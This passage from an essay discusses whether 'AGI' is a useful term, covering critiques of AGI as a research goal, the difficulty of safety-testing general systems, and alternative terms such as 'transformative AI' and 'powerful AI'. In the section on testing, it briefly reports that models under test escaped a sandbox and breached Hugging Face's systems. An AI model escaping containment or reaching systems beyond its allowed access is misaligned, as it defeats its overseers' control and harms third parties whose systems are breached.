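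Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) had made a broader version of this case in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They classified definitions of AGI by their assumptions and argued that many definitions present political and ethical choices as technical ones. Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality involves such a choice, because a model's score depends on the mix of tasks, and whoever picks the mix decides whose tasks matter. The charter's definition in effect weights tasks by how much people are paid to do them.

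This doesn't make the resulting number meaningless. A consumer price index also depends on which goods are included, and economists can calculate it once they have chosen them. The complaint is fair when someone announces the result without stating the choice, as happened in September.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and a larger group turned from definitions of AGI to its use as a goal for the field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people share a word and assume they share an aim. The September verdicts on Astra are a good example. Huang had accepted a test about founding a company, Brockman relied on a general impression, and Walsh wanted every human cognitive ability, so their verdicts hardly contradict one another.

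The group calls another of the six "generality debt". Developers who expect a technology to be flexible enough for anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and what would count as failure. Those questions are then left to users, such as a hospital that has to find out for itself whether a chatbot is safe for triage. The group also worries that fields adopt goals through luck and incentives rather than merit, that a vague goal encourages poor science, that researchers treat the goal as neutral when it isn't, and that people outside the field have too little say in it. It recommends stating goals specifically, pursuing several at once, and including more disciplines and communities.

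The case for specific goals is strong when someone has to evaluate a product, but weaker in research. LLMs came from work on a very unspecific objective, predicting text of every kind, and much of their usefulness is in tasks that nobody listed in advance. If the field had insisted on specific goals, it might have built better translation programs without discovering that one network could do so many other tasks.

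Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) take the point about scope much further in *The TESCREAL bundle*, arguing that nobody can adequately test a system for safety if it is supposed to do anything. Engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it should do and under what conditions, such as the maximum load of a bridge. A system without a defined application has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. Most of the paper argues that the ambition to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

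Gebru and Torres's argument applies to every non-specific model, whether or not it is intelligent. Developers can answer part of it by testing for particular dangers, as OpenAI does with hacking, because they can find out whether a model can break into a network without listing everything else it might do. But this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI knew well that models could hack, but it still misjudged what these ones would reach. Gebru and Torres seem right that a system's range makes it harder to show that it is safe. That is still far from impossible, though, and people accept other things that are too broad to test fully, such as personal computers.

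### Whether the wording changes what people believe

Many of these critics assume that the word itself affects people, for example by leading them to expect too much of a system. Experimental evidence from a related case suggests that names matter. *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer et al., 2022) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that varied only the name given to software that makes or supports decisions about people. The name affected how laypeople perceived the software's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

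Neither study tested the word "general", and there seems to be no experiment that isolates its effect, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a model's abilities, but call the model "AGI" for some readers, "general-purpose AI" for others and "a large language model" for the rest. They could then ask how many other tasks the model could do, how it compares with an expert, and how much better it will be in two years. If the word makes people expect explosive growth, the groups should answer the last question differently. Researchers would need about 400 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that "general" makes people expect explosive growth rests on anecdotes and the history of the term.

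### A vague destination

Irving defends the word by comparing it to driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no agreed boundary, but a driver leaving New York still knows to go west. The vagueness becomes a problem only when the driver arrives and needs to know which town to go to.

The drive is about 2,900 miles and the Bay Area is roughly 100 miles across, so at the start the uncertainty about the destination is about 3% of the trip. With 50 miles to go, it is twice the remaining distance. Similarly, Tyler Cowen considered a model from April 2025 to be AGI, while Demis Hassabis gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. Those dates would have seemed practically the same to a researcher in 1970, but they are completely different to an investor in 2026.

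The comparison also answers Milan's complaint that people now say AGI isn't well specified and then discuss when it will arrive. These aren't necessarily inconsistent, because one can estimate the length of a drive without knowing which exit to take.

"AGI" is less useful as the name of a goal if AI development has no single direction. In the correspondence that Milan published, Andrew Conner imagines someone in the nineteenth century predicting an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes far better than people, washed dishes about as well, and could barely sew clothes. Conner thinks it would be meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks as a whole. If AI is like that, its developers are moving towards many goals at different speeds, and the term is vague from the beginning. Conner still accepts that "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks"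 is meaningful and worth planning for. LeCun and his co-authors would dispute generality as a goal, since they want AI to specialise.

Both sides can be right about different uses. Even a vague idea of generality helps a laboratory choose between a better chess engine and a model that learns many games. The Microsoft agreement needed an exact boundary because money would be due when AGI arrived, which is when Irving expects the term to be least clear. The companies tried to set that boundary using a board's judgement, a profit figure and an expert panel before giving up.

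### Other terms

Several people have proposed terms to replace AGI, and each term keeps a different part of its meaning. "General-purpose AI", the EU's choice, still covers a wide range of tasks but requires only competence at them. "Transformative AI" doesn't require a wide range. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems could meet that definition.

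Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and loaded with associations from science fiction. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he instead uses "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model can use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Goldfeder and colleagues use "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" for the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to supply skills that humans lack entirely.

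| Term | Range | Level | Mechanism | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Above humans | None stated, but highly autonomous | None stated |
| General-purpose AI | A wide range of distinct tasks | Competent | None stated | None stated |
| Transformative AI | Any | Enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution | None stated | A very large effect on society, with no claim about self-improvement |
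| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields, and anything a remote worker can do | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Probably like today's LLMs, but not necessarily | None stated |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Anything important that humans do, and some things they can't | Above humans | Learning, with specialisation | None stated |

None of the five definitions includes an intelligence explosion. "General-purpose AI" is the closest to "non-specific" because it is the only one that leaves out both superhuman ability and upheaval. The other terms would not have settled the argument in September, but they would have made it clearer what the argument was about. Huang would have had to compare Astra with Nobel laureates in most fields before calling it "powerful AI", and wait to see whether it caused upheaval before calling it "transformative".
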